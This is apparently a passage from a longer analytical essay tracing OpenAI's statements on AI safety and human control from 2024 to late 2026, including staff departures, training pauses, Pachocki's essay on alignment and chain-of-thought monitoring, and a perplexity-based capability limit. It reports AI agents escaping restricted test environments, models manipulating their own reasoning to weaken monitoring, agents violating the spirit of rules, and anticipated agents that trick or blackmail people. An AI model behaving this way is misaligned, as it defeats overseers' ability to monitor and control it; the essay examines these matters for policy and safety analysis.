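Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, was among the most pessimistic. He told the *New York Times* there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and the New York Post (2024) repeated the figure. His estimate does not separate loss of control from misuse or other causes, and it is one informed person's judgement rather than a calculation others could check.

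Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained by August 2024. The co-founder John Schulman was among those who had left. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than an organised protest. He could not speak for all of them, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also said that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

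Some of the evidence is more favourable to OpenAI. Kokotajlo acknowledged he still had friends there working on AGI safety, and said some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to groups where they could do similar research. The company had set up a safety and security committee in May and put Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, on its board in August. But Kokotajlo doubted that the remaining staff could judge the race to AGI impartially. He was not surprised that AI companies conclude their winning would be good for humanity, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Such an incentive might lead sincere people to this belief, but it does not show that the belief is false.

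He was especially disappointed that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. He called this, "in some sense", a betrayal of the plan that people at the company had in 2022. Under that plan, developers would evaluate long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and legislators could then use these as a template. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system only fifteen months before, though a company can want federal licensing and still honestly object to a particular state bill. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith".

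Goldman also reported that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun disagreed. They thought AGI was decades away and that fear of it would lead to laws that stifled innovation. Progress since 2024 has made that timeline hard to defend, although it does not settle how dangerous AGI would be.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a different question. By readiness he meant being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely and for general benefit, which covers much more than keeping control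 of them.

Brundage left because he wanted to be independent and to publish more freely. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable, and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought the gaps were. He advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, and was pleased that the company was investing more in its safety culture. Of the people who left in 2024, he and Sutskever spoke most warmly of the company. But he did not think commercial incentives would make AI safe enough, because each developer assumes its rivals will cut corners and cannot verify that they aren't, so it has a reason to cut corners too.

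Steven Adler, who had led safety research and programmes at OpenAI, also worried about the race between developers. In January 2025 he announced that he had left late the previous year, and said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He wrote that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. Even if one developer wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, "maybe disastrously", which pushed everyone to go faster. His argument complicates OpenAI's usual defence that others would build the technology anyway, because every developer can say the same, and if they all act on it they produce the race he described.

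On the day of Adler's announcement, Altman responded to competition in the way Adler feared. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nolan reported that Altman found the competitor "invigorating" and would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. Eight months earlier, he and Brockman had said that safety might delay releases. The two statements are compatible if the products were already safe enough.

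### OpenAI's own texts, 2025 to June 2026

OpenAI used the phrase "human extinction" when it announced its Superalignment team in 2023. The phrase does not appear in the five main texts in which the company or Altman described the future of AI between early 2025 and June 2026. All five still discuss alignment or human control, some much more than others.

OpenAI wrote most about control in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It divided the possible failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society, and wrote that at worst they could bring "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". A misaligned system might have unintended effects, influence people or "undermine human control", and the consequences would grow with its power. OpenAI said that people had to be able to intervene and deactivate AI systems, even if the systems could copy themselves, work together and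 change their own objectives. It thought that greater intelligence could help to align superintelligence, but admitted that this was "not yet proven".

OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it had treated its early model GPT-2 with more caution than the model's abilities warranted. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual progress makes it more likely that lessons from one model apply to the next, but some faults may still appear only once a system can resist correction. OpenAI partly allowed for this when it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

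On 10 June 2025 Altman (2025) published "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," but most of the rest of the post is about abundance. He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but expected people to adapt to almost anything. He called AI tools that help to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he presented mainly as a source of faster progress. In 2015 he had feared that such feedback might seem slow and then "go vertical", whereas he now wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

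Near the end of the post, Altman set out a two-step plan for safety. The world should solve the alignment problem, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Putting alignment first is an improvement on his hope at OpenAI's founding that distribution would itself provide safety. However, he did not say how anyone would solve alignment or what should happen if nobody did. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their long-term interests but which they can switch off.

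The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that the plan amounted to "solve alignment" and then muddle through. He argued that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, and that history offers little guidance to a world where humans are no longer the most capable agents. He also saw a contradiction between giving users a lot of freedom and having every system act on what humanity collectively wants. In the same discussion, the AI forecaster Eli Lifland worried that the feed example is misleading, because developers might be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal, not just long-term ones. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took the post's thesis to be that "AI is all upside". That overstates it, since Altman did mention "serious challenges", though only briefly.

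Five months later the company was much more direct. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". It suggested that safety research could help the world decide whether the field should slow down as systems approached recursive self-improvement. It also said it was obvious that nobody should deploy a superintelligence without being able to "robustly align and control" it. These statements do not fit a steady softening of the company's tone since 2023. The deployment rule leaves a gap, though, because a developer could lose control of a system before release, during training or internal use.

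The rest of the post is about benefits, standards and policy. OpenAI wanted leading developers to share safety research and find ways to reduce racing. It wanted minimal new regulation for AI with roughly current capabilities, and opposed a "50-state patchwork" of American rules. It doubted that ordinary regulation could do much if superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed, and expected to work closely with national governments in that case. Altman had also wanted to leave weaker systems alone in 2023, but the November post omits his proposal from that year for an agency to license the strongest ones.

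In *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman put the risk of concentrated power first. His five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The specific dangers he described under resilience were models that make it easier to create a pathogen and models that are better at hacking, which are mostly problems of misuse. He wrote only briefly that OpenAI must also "continue to do great work" on alignment. Yet he expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious alignment or safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That describes a pause, though he did not use the word or say who would call one. He also called OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He was right about that, but GPT-2 was a weak model, so its safe release is poor evidence about more capable ones.

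*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published on 8 June, gave human control more prominence again, though still less than the distribution of power. Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the electrification of rural America and argued that the future would be safer with power "broadly distributed". They wrote that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control" and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Because commercial and national competition was hard to escape, they wanted an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow frontier development when necessary, but they named no event or measurement that should trigger a slowdown.

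The company's first goal in the same text was to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its own staff. They argued, much as Leike had for the Superalignment plan, that people would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. But Leike's automated researcher was meant to work on alignment, while the one in the 2026 plan would speed up AI research in general, including work that makes systems more capable and harder to control.

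## Calls for slowdowns and limits since July 2026

In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki said that an international organisation might one day coordinate a slowdown. By late July OpenAI had unilaterally stopped frontier training, the training of its most capable models. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) left OpenAI's restricted test environments several times in 2026, and the company twice paused frontier training.

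The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to work on its security, safety controls and monitoring. When the news came out on 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources into safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) gave both alignment and security as the company's reasons for slowing the development and release of new models. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI announced on 25 September that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It said it would not resume training until it had confirmed that the repair worked and had tested the system further by attacking it. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for recursive self-improvement,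 wrote that OpenAI had also stopped running its most capable models.

OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which counts in its favour. But it decided for itself when to resume after the first pause, and Kahn concluded from the September incident that OpenAI's new protections had been insufficient. The models were also unreleased, so OpenAI's 2025 rule about deployment did not cover them.

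### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September, between the two pauses, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Internal results, which he did not include, had given him a "strong expectation" that AI could keep improving at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement (RSI). He expected the systems of the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones, and to drive more and more of their own development. In a separate post on how far it had automated its own research, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", as Fortune (2026) reported.

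Pachocki described AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using enormous computing power, and the outcome sometimes surprises them. He thought a machine could become very dangerous if it surpassed people at enough things, even if not at everything.

He distinguished two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. Value alignment means that it holds high-level principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. For example, an assistant that tries to book the flight its user wants is goal-aligned. If it could get a seat only by cancelling a stranger's booking, and had no instructions for that case, what it did would depend on its values.

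Pachocki thought value alignment mattered more in the long run, and that the main difficulty was generalisation. Developers teach a model values in one set of situations, but as models become more capable, they work on more abstract problems in settings that are less and less like the ones in which they were taught. He wanted models to keep human values in those new settings too, whether or not they believed people were watching.

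Pachocki saw a weakness in each of the two main training methods. One rewards a model for following written principles while it learns to carry out tasks. This works well on average, but it depends on training having covered enough situations. In a July incident, he wrote, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The other method shapes the text from which a model first learns, so that it picks up a well-behaved character. Later training on very hard objectives may undo this, because the model can learn to twist its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thought this had probably happened to another company's model. Unlike Altman's 2015 argument, which was mostly about machines that did not exist, Pachocki's could draw on failures in current ones.

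Pachocki considered checking a model's alignment arguably more important than the methods for producing it, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation. OpenAI's main check has been to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Its developers try to reward only the outcome, not the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But OpenAI's tests indicated that this check was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has made models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Pachocki hoped that monitors with access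 to a network's internal activity would help, but he expected limited confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

Pachocki thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was defence against other AI. He wrote that models were becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that people had only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. He expected some agents to later pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. Defending against them would require "powerful, aligned AI". But if nobody has solved alignment well enough, a stronger defensive model may itself escape control. The argument therefore supports using existing models for defence more than it supports rapidly training stronger ones. Pachocki partly conceded this, writing that the need for defence must not become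 "an excuse for recklessness".

He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards for developers were in place, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He said OpenAI would also unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but he gave no measurement that would trigger this.

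In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he denied that greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled their Axios article on the essay *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The title is a fair reading of the essay, although OpenAI had just shown that it could also stop by itself.

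### What Altman and the staff said

In August, Altman was still talking mainly about concentrated power. He told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reported that he had also said he was concerned about AI acting autonomously and escaping human control. It linked his remarks about powerful companies to Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic.

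In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so a pause in training could also have freed chips for customers. When Amodei called that month for developers to pace themselves, Altman backed the idea. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports him saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. The following week he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter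 than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

By early November Altman was writing about human control for its own sake. He posted on X that people must never cede control to superintelligence, and that OpenAI opposed any future in which people only performed tasks that AI systems chose to reward. Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) summarised his remarks as a warning against surrendering decisions to advanced systems. Andrew O'Shei, who teaches app development, called Altman's position incoherent. In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (2026), he objected that Altman assumed people could build superintelligence and keep control of it. He also thought that the future Altman opposed had already arrived, since programmers who refuse to use AI tools will lose their jobs to colleagues who use them. Employers still decide who keeps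 their job, so this isn't loss of control in the usual sense, but it suggests how competition could lead people to give up control gradually, without any AI system escaping.

On 28 July, before Altman spoke up, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to have a practical way to slow the work, whereas the much smaller group behind the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter had mainly wanted freedom to speak. Siddiqui reported that by the time Altman discussed a pause with his staff in September, some employees had resigned and warnings from former researchers had spread widely online.

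### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies need to agree on what to measure if they are to slow down together. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's scores, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its position.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct token. For *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability given to the *i*-th correct one:

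perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code and reports the logarithm, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

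Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. He considers ordinary benchmarks open to interpretation and easy to game, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger thezvi quoted an employee of the evaluation group METR who preferred using perplexity to limiting compute alone. Perplexity reflects the gains researchers keep making from the same amount of compute. Developers can also measure it during pretraining, before they turn a model into an agent.

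Scores from different companies are hard to compare, however. Suppose two models both give a short passage a probability of 1/64. One splits the passage into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8, for a perplexity of 8. The other splits it into three tokens and gives each 1/4, for a perplexity of 4, although it predicts the passage no better. O’Shei raised this objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026), but developers can correct for it by averaging over characters instead of tokens. The choice of text is a harder problem. Rivals cannot repeat OpenAI's test without OpenAI's source code, and if the company shared that code, it could end up in training data and spoil the test.

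A more serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before answering, so a cap at GPT-4's level would have prevented little of it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap from 19 downloadable reasoning models. He fitted a line that predicts a model's score on a general capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't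 sure they would, and companies under a cap would also put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

Companies could also cheat. Ivanov gave the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. Newsroom America reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, also thought that companies could game the measure and that it did not reflect a model's full range of abilities. Anthropic prefers to use several measures, but it later shared information about its own scores.

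Even an honestly measured score is little direct evidence about control. O'Shei pointed out that it can't be used to predict what an agent will do with access to other software. It also doesn't show whether the agent will let people stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a company could not know beforehand which score was dangerous. Perplexity is connected to control in one indirect way, because Pachocki had reported in September that better pretraining makes models smarter without any written reasoning for people to monitor. A falling score may therefore be a sign that this kind of monitoring is about to get weaker.

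### The proposal of 30 November

On 30 November, in OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control of the future, and gave this as a reason both for the limits and for continuing to build AI. They still thought it imperative to build smarter AI, which they credited with speeding up science and strengthening national security.

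Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first, quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*, was that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as developers became more confident in their safety methods and as people's own abilities grew. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. If Pachocki was right that monitoring is already getting less reliable, that threshold may be close.

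Their reason for the first principle differs from OpenAI's earlier plans. In 2025 Altman wanted the world to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He and Brockman now wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is plausible for both kinds of alignment that Pachocki described. A system with good values might make good decisions itself instead of leaving them to people. If a system instead pursues the goals people set, they might not understand its plans well enough to know when to stop it. Better alignment would not help people understand such a system, but limiting its capability could keep it from getting too far beyond their understanding.

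Altman and Brockman also vowed that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future, and they thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. The vow goes further than anything in the 2023 text they wrote with Sutskever, in which the three called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult". But somebody has to decide whether a particular way of building superintelligence would surrender control, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to decide that it would not.

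Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that did not. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. Downes thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh on the second principle, which would be a real restriction if somebody enforced it. But the proposed limits are relative to people, while perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", compares models with one another. Developers would need other evidence to translate the limits into a score.

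OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki made the same argument in an interview with MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America. He wanted the industry to set a "stopping point" for how capable models may become, and warned that a company that slowed down alone might hand control of the technology's future to one that did not. Altman hoped discussion of perplexity would build on a voluntary White House accord in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards.

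The argument is persuasive about incentives, and Brundage and Adler had both described the same problem after leaving OpenAI. Those incentives also make the lack of a verifier more serious, because if a company loses ground by obeying a limit, each signatory has a reason to exceed it secretly and to suspect the others of doing so. An outside inspector would need access to unreleased models and a test that every company accepted. Pachocki had suggested in September that auditors or governments could enforce safety standards, but Altman and Brockman did not assign enforcement to either.
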